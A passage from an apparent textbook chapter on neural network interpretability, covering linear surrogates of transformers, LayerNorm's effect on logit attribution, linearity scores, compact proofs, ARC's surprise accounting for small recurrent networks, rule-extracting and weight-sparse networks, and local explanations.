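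The second term would also be linear if the attention shares Aⱼ stayed the same, but they depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest running the model twice, recording the attention shares in the first run and holding them fixed in the second. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens. Ameisen and colleagues use this method, together with other adjustments, in their local surrogate. The matrix W_U W_OV W_E is the same for every text, but how much each token counts depends on the shares.

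MLP layers remain nonlinear even when attention is held fixed, because of their activation functions. The direct path bypasses these layers, but they also take the embedding as input, so in a full transformer the direct path is only part of a token's effect on the next-token prediction.

### What normalisation does to a linear path

Most transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer and again before W_U. The usual method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, then multiplies by learned weights and adds learned constants. Every step except the division is linear or adds a constant, so it can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. Elhage and colleagues point out that dividing by σ multiplies every path through that normalisation step by the same number. The direct path into the logits is then (1/σ) times a fixed table.

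Suppose the direct path from "Barack" contributes 6 to the logit for "Obama" and 2 to the logit for "Smith" before division by σ. The contributions become 3 and 1 if σ is 2, or 1.5 and 0.5 if σ is 4. The contribution to "Obama" is always three times the contribution to "Smith", but both sizes depend on everything else in the residual stream.

This also makes it unclear how much a component contributes. The simplified normalisation from the previous section divides a pair of numbers by √(x₁² + x₂²). Suppose one component writes (3, 0) to the residual stream and another writes (0, 4). The total is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the first number becomes 3/5 = 0.6 after normalisation. With the length held at 5, the second component contributes nothing to that 0.6. But removing the second component leaves (3, 0), which has length 3, so the first number rises to 1. Measured by removal, the second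 component has an effect of −0.4.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how far apart these two calculations are in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. For each attention head, they compared direct logit attribution, which holds σ at its recorded value, with the effect of removing the head's output from the final residual stream and normalising again. Across 1,000 sequences of text, the average difference was 49 per cent of the average size of the removal effect. They treat removal as the true direct effect and attribution as an approximation to it. But attribution has the advantage that, with σ fixed, the contributions of all the components plus a constant add up exactly to the logit, which removal effects generally do not.

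Baroni and colleagues then removed the problem by replacing σ with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and training the model a little more after each replacement. Once every σ was constant, the difference between the two calculations was zero, as the algebra requires. On filtered text, the modified model's average prediction loss (a measure of error) was about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best comparison model's, depending on the size of GPT-2.

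On an unfiltered collection of text, a few sequences raised the average loss of the largest modified model to 130, compared with about 2.4 for the original, although the typical loss hardly changed. The linear paths are exact only for the modified models. Baroni and colleagues say that these models have similar internals to the originals but warn against treating them as identical.

The final step of a language model is exactly linear without any such changes. If h is the last hidden state (the residual stream after the final normalisation), the logits are W_U h. Adding a given vector to h therefore changes each logit by a fixed amount, whatever the text. The difference between two tokens' logits is also linear in h and equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

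This shows how the model turns h into a prediction, but not how it computed h from the text. The absolute-value network is linear in the same limited sense, because its output is the sum of its two neurons' outputs. Anyone who claims that part of a network is linear therefore has to name the variables it is linear in, as well as the rule for finding that part.

### The best linear fit under a distribution

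When no linear formula is exact over all the inputs of interest, the linear component can be defined as the one with the smallest average squared error. Which formula that is depends on how often each input occurs. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variance in the output that the formula accounts for. R² is 1 when the fit is exact and 0 when the formula does no better than a constant.

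Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the best fit directly from the weights of a network with one hidden layer, provided that its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. They use a result known as Stein's lemma, which implies that the best linear slope equals the average slope of the function. Under a standard Gaussian, half of all inputs to ReLU are negative, where its slope is 0, and half are positive, where its slope is 1. The best slope is therefore 1/2, and the calculation of R² goes as follows:

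- The average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so the best fit is x/2 + 0.40.
- The average squared output is 1/2, so the variance of the output is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341.
- The variance of x/2 is 1/4.
- R² is 0.25/0.341, or about 0.73.

The best slope for the same neuron changes with the input distribution. If the average input is 1 instead of 0, with the same spread, ReLU is on about 84 per cent of the time and the best slope is 0.84. With an average of −1, the slope is 0.16. The slope is 1 and the fit is exact when all inputs are positive, and the slope is 0 when they are all negative.

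The R² of individual neurons is also a poor guide to how they behave in combination. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each have an R² of 0.73 under a standard Gaussian. Subtracting the second from the first gives x, with an R² of 1. Adding them gives |x|, which is exactly linear on each side of zero but has an R² of 0, because the slopes of the two neurons' best linear fits, 1/2 and −1/2, cancel.

The best linear fit to a whole network need not match the network's exact formula in any region. The four-region network from the previous section, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is an example. Its effective matrices are (0, 2), (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). If both inputs are independent standard Gaussians, each region contains a quarter of the inputs, and the average of the four matrices is (0, 1). The best linear fit is therefore x₂, again with an R² of about 0.73, but none of the four regions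 has x₂ as its formula.

### How linear trained networks are

Belrose and Rigg applied their method to a network with one hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They modelled the images of each digit as a Gaussian with matching averages and correlations. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the unexplained share of the variance in the network's output rose sharply for the best linear fit but stayed nearly constant for the best quadratic fit, which also includes squares and products of inputs. The quadratic fit still explained over 95 per cent of the variance at the end of training.

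They also checked whether the network relied on the features that the linear fit had identified. The fit uses ten directions in the 784-dimensional space of images. Removing the four most important directions from every image brought the network's accuracy below 50 per cent, and removing all ten reduced it to roughly chance, although people could still read the digits. The linear fit is not exact, but it did identify features that the network relied on.

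The same idea can apply to a single layer of a language model. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) fitted a linear map to the inputs and outputs of individual MLP layers in six models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, using 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. It then replaced one layer at a time with its linear map and measured the change in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would match the model's uncertainty. For four of the models, the table gives the replacements that resulted in the lowest and highest perplexity.

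| Model | Lowest increase in perplexity | Highest increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (excluding the first layer) | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

The largest increase in perplexity came from the first layer of Pythia-2.8B. Balogh concludes that most MLP computation is close to linear, but perplexity is an indirect test of this. A small increase may mean that the linear map closely matches the layer, or that the rest of the model depends little on the layer's output. The figures also come from replacing one layer at a time, and errors could build up if several were replaced.

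Balogh also looked for tokens on which the linear map did badly. In one layer of GPT-2 Medium, he found 221 on which it did consistently badly in a sample of Wikipedia articles. He could test 149 of these in other Wikipedia articles, and the map still did badly on only 47. The correlation between how badly it did on a token in the two samples was close to zero (0.04). Whether a token needed the nonlinear computation depended mainly on its context, so a list of tokens doesn't reliably predict where the linear map will work.

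### The linearity score

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, applies the best-fit idea to a whole network and calls the resulting R² the linearity score. If f is the network and g is the linear surrogate that fits it best, the score is

λ(f) = 1 − (average of (f − g)²) / (variance of f)

The score measures g's fidelity to the network, not its accuracy. The best linear fit does at least as well as a constant on the distribution used to fit it. Eshbaugh gives the score's range as anything up to 1, but negative scores can arise only from imperfect fitting or from testing on different data.

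In a first test, he trained a ReLU network on noisy samples of x·sin(x) for x between −4 and 4. The network's predictions had an R² of 0.98 against the data, and its linearity score was −0.01. The score is near zero because the function has the same value at x and −x, so the best straight line through it is flat. The absolute-value network would also score near zero for this reason, even though it needs only two linear pieces.

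On the second dataset, which covered medical insurance costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 against the true costs, compared with 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data. The linear surrogate matched the network well, with a linearity score of 0.92, but its R² against the true costs was only 0.67. Eshbaugh concludes that a surrogate can be faithful to a network and still miss what makes the network better than a simple model.

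The conclusion is sound, but the gap between 0.78 and 0.67 is surprisingly large. If both linear models were least-squares fits over the same inputs, a gap of 0.11 would mean a linear correction could remove about 85 per cent of the network's squared error (0.11 out of 0.13). A well-trained network should not have so much error that a linear correction could remove. Some of the gap may therefore come from how Eshbaugh fitted or sampled the models.

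His third test used house prices in California. He trained the models on districts in the middle 80 per cent of incomes, then tested them on that group and on the bottom and top 10 per cent. The linearity score was about 0.65 in the middle and top groups and 0.29 in the bottom group. In the middle group, the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 higher than the network's. In the top group it was 0.086 lower, although the surrogate's fidelity to the network was almost the same as in the middle group.

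Eshbaugh takes the score of 0.29 as a sign that the network is highly nonlinear for low incomes. That follows only if he fitted a new surrogate to that group. If he kept the surrogate from the middle group, as the design suggests, the network could be perfectly linear for low incomes but with a different slope.

### Components that are additive but not linear

A low linearity score does not show that a network's inputs interact. The function |x₁| + |x₂| has a score of 0 under a standard Gaussian, yet two graphs, one for each input, describe it completely. Functional ANOVA, a statistical technique that the statistician Giles Hooker has applied to black-box models, separates curved effects of single inputs from effects that depend on several inputs together. For two inputs, it splits the function into four terms:

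f(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

The constant f₀ is the average output. The term f₁ is the output averaged over x₂ at each value of x₁, minus f₀. The term f₂ does the same for x₂, and the interaction f₁₂ is the remainder. If the inputs are independent, f₁, f₂ and f₁₂ are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of f. The sum f₀ + f₁ + f₂ is then the best additive approximation to the network, just as the linear fit is the best linear one.

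For the four-region network with independent standard Gaussian inputs, f₀ and f₁ are zero and f₂ is x₂. The interaction has the same magnitude as the input closer to zero, and it is positive when the two inputs have the same sign and negative otherwise. At (3, 1), x₂ is 1 and the interaction is 1, so the network outputs 2. At (−3, 1), the interaction is −1 and the output is 0. The additive part fits the network no better than the linear fit does, so the 27 per cent of the variance that the linear fit misses is all interaction.

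This split also depends on the distribution. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with an average of zero, the product x₁x₂ is pure interaction. If both averages are 1, the same product equals

1 + (x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1)

With a variance of 1 for each input, the last three terms have equal variances, so two thirds of the variance is now additive.

When inputs are correlated, averaging over x₂ as though it were independent of x₁ can include combinations that never occur, such as a house with one room and six bedrooms, where the network's output may be arbitrary. Hooker generalised the decomposition to weight combinations by how often they occur, but its terms are no longer simple averages, and their variances need not sum to the total variance.

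## When an exact rewriting also explains

An exact surrogate may be a decision tree with millions of nodes or, as with the tomato network, a rule that fits in one sentence. Rudin's argument that explanations "must be wrong" implies that no genuine black box has an exact surrogate as readable as the tomato rule. The argument has four steps:

1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model that is supposed to reproduce the black box's behaviour.
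2. An explanation that was completely faithful to what the black box computes would equal the black box.
3. Nobody would then need the black box, because the explanation could take its place. The black box would have been interpretable all along.
4. A black box is a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, so it is not interpretable. No explanation of it can therefore be completely faithful.

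Step 4 does not apply to models that are merely proprietary, because a secret formula may be a simple one.

### Same function, different description

The argument depends on whether "equal" in step 2 means that the two models compute the same function or are written the same way.

If "equal" means the same description, step 2 is false for anyone who judges faithfulness by outputs, since the tomato rule matches its network on all six inputs without repeating any of its weights. If "equal" means the same function, step 2 is true, but a network then counts as interpretable under step 3 whenever a readable equivalent exists, even if nobody has found it. The argument is valid on this reading, but its conclusion, that a function with no readable exact description has no readable exact explanation, is close to a definition. The argument doesn't help decide whether a particular network computes such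 a function.

Rudin also wants a stricter kind of faithfulness, in which an explanation follows the computation as well as matching the predictions, as her objection to ProPublica's model of COMPAS shows. An explanation that reproduced every step would indeed be about as long as the network, but an explanation can follow some steps and leave out others. For example, two neurons in the tomato network compute the same result, so a reader who wants to know why the network never classes a yellow tomato as ripe can ignore one of them.

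Anyone who deploys a network together with an exact surrogate still faces a practical dilemma. The surrogate can replace the network if it is readable, and is no improvement on the weights if it isn't. The network may still have been useful for finding the surrogate, as it was for the tomato rule, and an auditor may have to examine a network that somebody else insists on using.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's policy proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. This policy does not require exact surrogates. Her main example is COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors into account. Rudin reports that a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. The list could replace COMPAS, but it does not explain COMPAS, because two equally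 accurate models can disagree about many individuals.

Her evidence comes mostly from data with a modest number of meaningful features. For example, in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, but argues that some forms of interpretability are possible there without losing accuracy.

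### How short an account has to be

An exact account can be readable or unreadable, so we need a way to measure readability. Vidal and Ferry note that researchers usually treat simplicity as a stand-in for transparency and prefer compact models with few features and interactions. Rudin cites a limit of about seven items that people can handle at once.

The number of nodes or leaves in a decision tree, the obvious measure of its complexity, can be misleadingly high or low. The hand-built version of M(2,2), the small network that finds the lower of two numbers, becomes a tree with four leaves that all contain the same formula, so the tree looks more complicated than the function it computes. A tree can also look simpler than it is, because a single node may test an inequality with dozens of coefficients.

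Description length avoids the second problem by counting everything in the account, usually in bits. It also allows a comparison with the network. The network that predicted forest types has about 5,600 weights and biases in its hidden layers, while its tree has 7.6 million nodes, more than a thousand for each weight or bias. But the tomato rule is much shorter than the list of weights.

However, the shortest exact description of a network may explain nothing about it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs and an apparently random arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates. It outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. The single word "TRUE" is an exact surrogate for the circuit and about as short as a description can be, but it does not explain why the gates never combine to produce FALSE. An explanation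 has to refer to the gates. Proof length and surprise accounting are both attempts to measure how well an account connects a mechanism to its behaviour.

### Short proofs about a network

Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but the proof is long and requires no understanding of the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether such understanding makes a shorter proof possible. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head, no MLP layer and a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

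The researchers first worked out how the transformers do this. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention weight relative to the others by about 3.4. The head then copies the number it attends to most. A separate direct path from the last number to the output has little effect.

They used this account to build 102 proof strategies, each of which computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. One strategy checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It relies on a theorem that a transformer of this form gets a full sequence right if it gets all the relevant simplified sequences right. Shorter proofs also group numbers well below the largest, or replace parts of the weights with simple patterns. Every proof assumes worst-case values for whatever the account leaves unexplained,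 so the guarantee is certain even though the account is only approximate.

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check simplified sequences | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also replace attention and the direct path with simple patterns | 2²¹ (2 million) | 61.0% |
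| The same, with a cruder limit on the leftover error | 2²² (4 million) | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The last two proofs use the same simple patterns, so the drop from 61 per cent to almost nothing comes entirely from how they handle what the patterns leave out.

In these transformers, the leftover part is small. The main pattern in the attention weights is about 620 times stronger than the next one. But the attention weights are a product of several matrices, and Gross and colleagues found that simplifying each matrix separately made the guarantee worthless. They didn't know how the individual errors combined, so they had to assume the worst case, in which the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. For example, if a hundred components each add an error of plus or minus 1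 at random, the total will typically be about 10, but a proof that uses only the sizes of the errors has to allow for 100. In a deeper network, these allowances can grow from layer to layer.

The guarantees partly reflect the quality of the explanation. Among proofs that simplified attention to its main pattern, the guarantee was tighter for transformers in which that pattern was more dominant, even when the proofs were equally long. In the clearest case, the pattern's dominance accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in tightness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general test of explanations. The test turns an explanation into a program that computes a guarantee from the weights, then measures how tight the guarantee is and how little computation it takes. However, Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about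 the transformers.

### Modular addition as an integral

The transformers that find the largest number have no MLP layer, usually the hardest part of a transformer to summarise. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. The network answers all 3,481 pairs correctly. Earlier work had found that such networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, where addition wraps round automatically. For inputs a and b, the neurons in this network receive an angle proportional to (a + b)/2 and have to double it. The earlier work had confirmed the doubling only by trying every input, which left the MLP unexplained.

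Yip and colleagues found that the neurons carry out a form of numerical integration, in which the area under a curve is approximated by a row of rectangles. Each neuron has an angle φ of its own, which the researchers read from its incoming weights, and the angle in its outgoing weights is almost exactly 2φ. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread angles, their total contribution to the score for a possible answer c would be, up to a scaling factor,

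∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over the full circle, and k is a frequency multiplied by 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, which is the correct answer. The calculation splits ReLU into x/2 + |x|/2, one of the splits given in the previous section. The x/2 term integrates to zero, so the doubling comes from the |x|/2 term.

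The real network has a limited number of neurons for each of its four main frequencies, so its sum differs slightly from the integral. Yip and colleagues tried every input and measured an average error of 3 to 5 per cent. They also calculated a limit on the error directly from the weights, in time proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible inputs to the sum, and got between 48 and 70 per cent. A limit below 100 per cent still gives some information about the neurons, but these limits are more than ten times the actual error. Where rectangles overlap in one place and leave a gap next to it, the two errors partly cancel, and the researchers had no efficient way to account for this. The limits apply only to the integration, not to how often the network's final answer is right.

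This account predicts that the network's scores should shrink for certain differences between a and b, but a formula without that effect fitted the scores better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. The account had missed a weaker signal in the same neurons, at twice the main frequency, which makes up for the shrinkage. The integration also varied between networks. Of 151 networks trained with different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all the relevant neurons. Within those 100, all the measured errors were below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the combinations of network and frequency.

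### Counting surprise

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long term, because a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between components. It instead proposes heuristic explanations, which treat the leftover parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and can then be revised. For the transformers that find the largest number, a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. Unlike a proved minimum, though, such an estimate can be wrong.

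Surprise accounting is ARC's way of judging these explanations. It measures surprise in bits: an event with a chance of 1 in 2 counts as 1 bit, and an event with a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ counts as n bits. The total for an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could easily have been different. The second measures how surprising the behaviour remains once those facts are known. They roughly correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its guarantee, but both terms are in bits, so one can add them.

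ARC's circuit that always outputs TRUE shows how the count works. Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, which makes 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time when its inputs are random. That fact takes 1 bit to state and reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The circuit's top and bottom halves also have related patterns of gates.

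| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, these patterns make the bottom half the exact negation of the top half. The last gate therefore computes the OR of a value and its negation, which is always true. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and negating it, so there was probably no further pattern to find.

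These counts depend on what we treat as random beforehand. Noticing the OR gate takes 1 bit only because we assume that each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR. With eight equally likely types of gate, it would take 3 bits.

### The 40 bits of M(2,2)

For M(2,2), the fact to be explained is an error rate of only about 1 in 13,000. ARC adds up the surprise as follows:

- Rescaling the neurons so that the input weights are 1 and −1 costs nothing, because it does not depend on what the network learned.
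- Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between the two steps is larger or smaller than 1 in size, costs 14 bits.
- The general form of the network's formula in each of its six sectors follows from those checks, so it costs nothing more.
- Checking which of the two coefficients is larger in each of the four outer sectors costs 4 bits.
- Checking that the coefficients agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the two middle sectors costs 11 bits per sector, or 22 in all.

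The total is 40 bits. The error rate then follows by calculation, so almost no surprise remains.

ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it, or roughly how far training narrowed down the possible weights. It considers 40 bits a plausible match for M(2,2), because training probably had to make the coefficients in the middle sectors nearly equal. This is a judgement, since ARC did not measure the optimisation separately.

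ARC also uses a more practical test, which compares an explanation with sampling. A mechanistic estimate is a value for the network's accuracy deduced from its structure, rather than measured by running examples and counting errors. The test measures how close the estimate comes to the true accuracy, on average, for a given amount of computation. For M(2,2), a few operations gave the accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples to get that close.

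### Why the method stops working

The account of M(2,2) goes through the linear regions one by one. This is practical with six regions, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, and a recurrent network gets deeper with every number it reads. M(16,10), the largest network that ARC has studied closely, has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers, so one run involves 160 on/off states, which could in principle form 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) patterns.

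Even if only a tiny share of the patterns can occur, checking all of those would use too many bits. Training cannot have selected the network more precisely than the weights specify it, so the information in the weights is an upper limit on the bits of optimisation. M(16,10) has 432 weights, which hold 13,824 bits at 32 bits each. An account that used one surprising fact about each of 14,000 regions would exceed that limit, so it would be exact but would not count as an explanation by ARC's standard. The computation would grow in the same way, and sampling would soon take less computation.

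M(4,3) falls between these two networks, with four neurons and 32 weights. It finds the position of the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. The resulting accuracy estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, although it is less sure than for M(2,2). The analysis also led to a hand-built version with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

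M(16,10) finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. Here ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, work together to keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, they do approximately the following:

new neuron 2 = old neuron 2 + old neuron 4

new neuron 4 = ReLU(latest number − old neuron 2 − old neuron 4)

Both neurons start at zero. If the inputs begin with 3, 5 and 4, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0). The two values add up to 3, 5 and 5, the largest input so far at each step. Neuron 4, the second value in each pair, equals the amount by which the latest input raised the maximum.

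Three more neurons build on this pair. One compares the maximum with the latest number, and the other two each compare the latest number with a maximum that leaves out one of the earlier numbers. These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and reaches 99 per cent accuracy.

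The hand-built network, however, needs 22 neurons, while the trained one, M(16,10), has only 16, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones. Most of the 11 neurons it did not explain have many strong connections. Its descriptions of the other five are approximate, and their errors matter more for more complex neurons. ARC does not regard M(16,10) as understood, because it could not use its findings to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

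### ARC's challenge

In January 2026, ARC challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates the accuracy of M(16,10) from its structure as well as random sampling does for the same amount of computation. This is a high standard, because for a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, an estimate from 1,000 random samples has a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points, and 10,000 samples reduce this to about 0.2. To keep a lucky guess from winning, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered versions of the network.

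Informal attempts have since made progress on the mechanism. One found that the activity of four neurons closely follows a linear formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the sequence of on/off states is fairly stable after a large number arrives, so the matrices for several steps can be multiplied into one, as in a feedforward ReLU network. Both relied partly on patterns observed while running the network, whereas the challenge requires deductions from the weights. Neither included evidence that it could estimate the accuracy as efficiently as sampling.

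### Networks built to have short accounts

The training of M(16,10) did not reward readability. Rudin prefers the alternative of restricting a model's form before training so that a readable account is available afterward.

In *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues do this by limiting the inputs to each part of a network. Their networks consist of small blocks, each with at most nine inputs, and every block input and output is 0 or 1. A block can use ordinary weights and ReLUs internally. Since nine inputs have only 2⁹ = 512 combinations, a computer can try them all, write down the block's complete truth table and convert it into a short logical rule. The final layer gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights of the rules that apply.

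In one example, a block outputs 1 only for people who were born in the UK, were not born in the US, did not go to university and are not married. Nobody is born in both countries, so the second condition is unnecessary and the method removes it. The shorter rule still agrees with the network for every person who could exist, but not for every combination of input zeros and ones.

Up to this point, the rules and the network give the same outputs on all possible cases. A further step makes the rules inexact by merging blocks whose truth tables are very similar but not always identical. On Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the two kinds of simplification together reduced the total length of the rules from 909 to 673 and the accuracy from 84.6 to 84.2 per cent. On the COMPAS data, the length fell from 343 to 155 and the accuracy stayed at 66.4 per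 cent, though individual predictions may have changed.

The restriction reduces accuracy only slightly on data of this type. Before simplification, large versions of these networks did about as well as or better than ordinary neural networks on four of five benchmarks. On the fifth, which covered hospital patients with diabetes, their accuracy was 58.4 per cent, compared with 60.3 per cent for ordinary networks. But the large versions produce very long sets of rules. The next table gives the accuracy of the simplified rules, with their total length in brackets, and compares them with a generalised linear model that learns weighted rules directly from the data. HELOC is a dataset about consumer credit.

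| Dataset | Rules from a large network | Rules from a small network | Generalised linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.7% (4,893) | 66.4% (155) | 68.5% (20) |
| Adult | 85.1% (22,896) | 84.2% (673) | 85.2% (23) |
| HELOC | 73.3% (103,763) | 72.7% (574) | 73.2% (104) |

On all three datasets, the generalised linear model is about as accurate as the large network and has far shorter rules than either network. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that it offers the better trade-off but report that it cannot handle more than two classes or datasets with tens of thousands of features. These results support Rudin's view that a simple model is often available for such data. They also show that exact conversion does not guarantee readability, since the network produced 9,472 rules on a genetic dataset with 23,689 features.

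When the rules are short, readers can find problems in them that accuracy figures don't show. One network trained on the Adult dataset reduced to four small diagrams and was right 83.6 per cent of the time. One diagram counts against people born in Peru, Mexico or Nicaragua, so Benamira and colleagues expect the model to do badly in South America.

### Language models with few connections

Truth tables are practical only for small blocks with yes-or-no inputs, which rules out an ordinary transformer. OpenAI researchers took a less strict approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained language models in which most weights must be exactly zero, so each component connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on that task. The remaining components form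 a circuit that is supposed to carry out the task.

The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models without the restriction) with a similar prediction loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model did depend on it. The comparison matches models by loss, so it doesn't account for any extra size or training that the sparse models needed to reach that loss. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), describes sparse models as keeping "some language modeling capability", which suggests that the restriction makes them worse at language modeling.

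A sparse circuit is also not an exact surrogate. It covers one task and matches the full model only to a chosen level of accuracy. The researchers could raise that accuracy as far as they liked, but only by adding connections. A sparse model does not explain an existing dense one either, because it is a different network. To link the two, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains a sparse model together with linear maps that translate between its internal states and those of a dense model. Training encourages mixtures of sparse and dense layers to predict text well, but this does not make the translation exact.

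The follow-up tested whether individual weights have a meaning that people can state and check. In a dense model, the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. A substantial share of the sparse models' non-zero weights passed the tests, far more than in the dense models used for comparison. Explaining each weight still doesn't explain the network, because much of what matters is how the weights combine. In ARC's count for M(2,2), checks on individual weights account for 14 of the 40 bits, and the other 26 come from comparing the coefficients that the weights jointly produce.

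## Models that match the network on only some inputs

A description of a network may be short if it covers only some inputs, even when a description covering every input would be too long. The four-region network, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), needs four formulas, but it outputs exactly 2x₂ wherever x₁ is greater than |x₂|. Someone who works only with such inputs can ignore the other three formulas. A partial surrogate is a simple model together with a domain of validity, the set of inputs on which it is supposed to hold.

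### A region, a model and a tolerance

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, define a local explanation of a classifier f at an input x as a pair (R, g). R is a region that contains x, and g is a simple classifier meant to imitate f inside R. If x′ is an input drawn at random from the data distribution, two quantities describe the pair:

local loss = probability that g(x′) differs from f(x′), given that x′ is in R

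local mass = probability that x′ is in R

Local loss measures the lack of fidelity within the region, and local mass is the region's coverage. The user also sets a tolerance γ and accepts the explanation if its local loss is below γ. For a network that outputs numbers, an average squared difference can replace the probability of disagreement.

Some methods produce a separate explanation for each input. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg score such a method by the share of inputs whose explanations have a loss above a set tolerance. They prefer this to the average loss because a method that is slightly wrong everywhere can have the same average as one that is badly wrong in a few places.

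If R is the single point x, any g that returns f(x) has a local loss of zero, but the user learns nothing from it beyond the output. When R is the whole input space, g has to be a global surrogate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg do not say how large the local mass should be, and they treat it as a property of an explanation rather than as a score.

Suppose someone uses the four-region network as a classifier that answers "yes" when its output is positive. The rule "yes if x₂ is positive" gives the same answer in the right, top and bottom wedges. In the left wedge the network outputs 0, so its answer is always "no", but the rule gives "yes" for half of the inputs there. With independent standard Gaussian inputs, the figures are as follows:

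| Surrogate | Region | Local mass | Local loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is 2x₂ | Right wedge | 25% | 0 |
| "Yes" if x₂ is positive | All but the left wedge | 75% | 0 |
| "Yes" if x₂ is positive | Whole plane | 100% | 12.5% |

Local loss is an average over the region, so it can be low even when the surrogate is useless in part of that region. A user with a tolerance of 15 per cent would accept the surrogate in the last row, but all its errors fall in the left wedge, where it does no better than a coin toss.

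Coverage also depends on the distribution of inputs. The formula 2x₂ is exact throughout the right wedge for any distribution, but the share of inputs in the wedge varies. If the average of x₁ rose from 0 to 2, with the same spread, the wedge would contain about 85 per cent of inputs. With an average of −2, it would contain less than 1 per cent.

### Exact for one input

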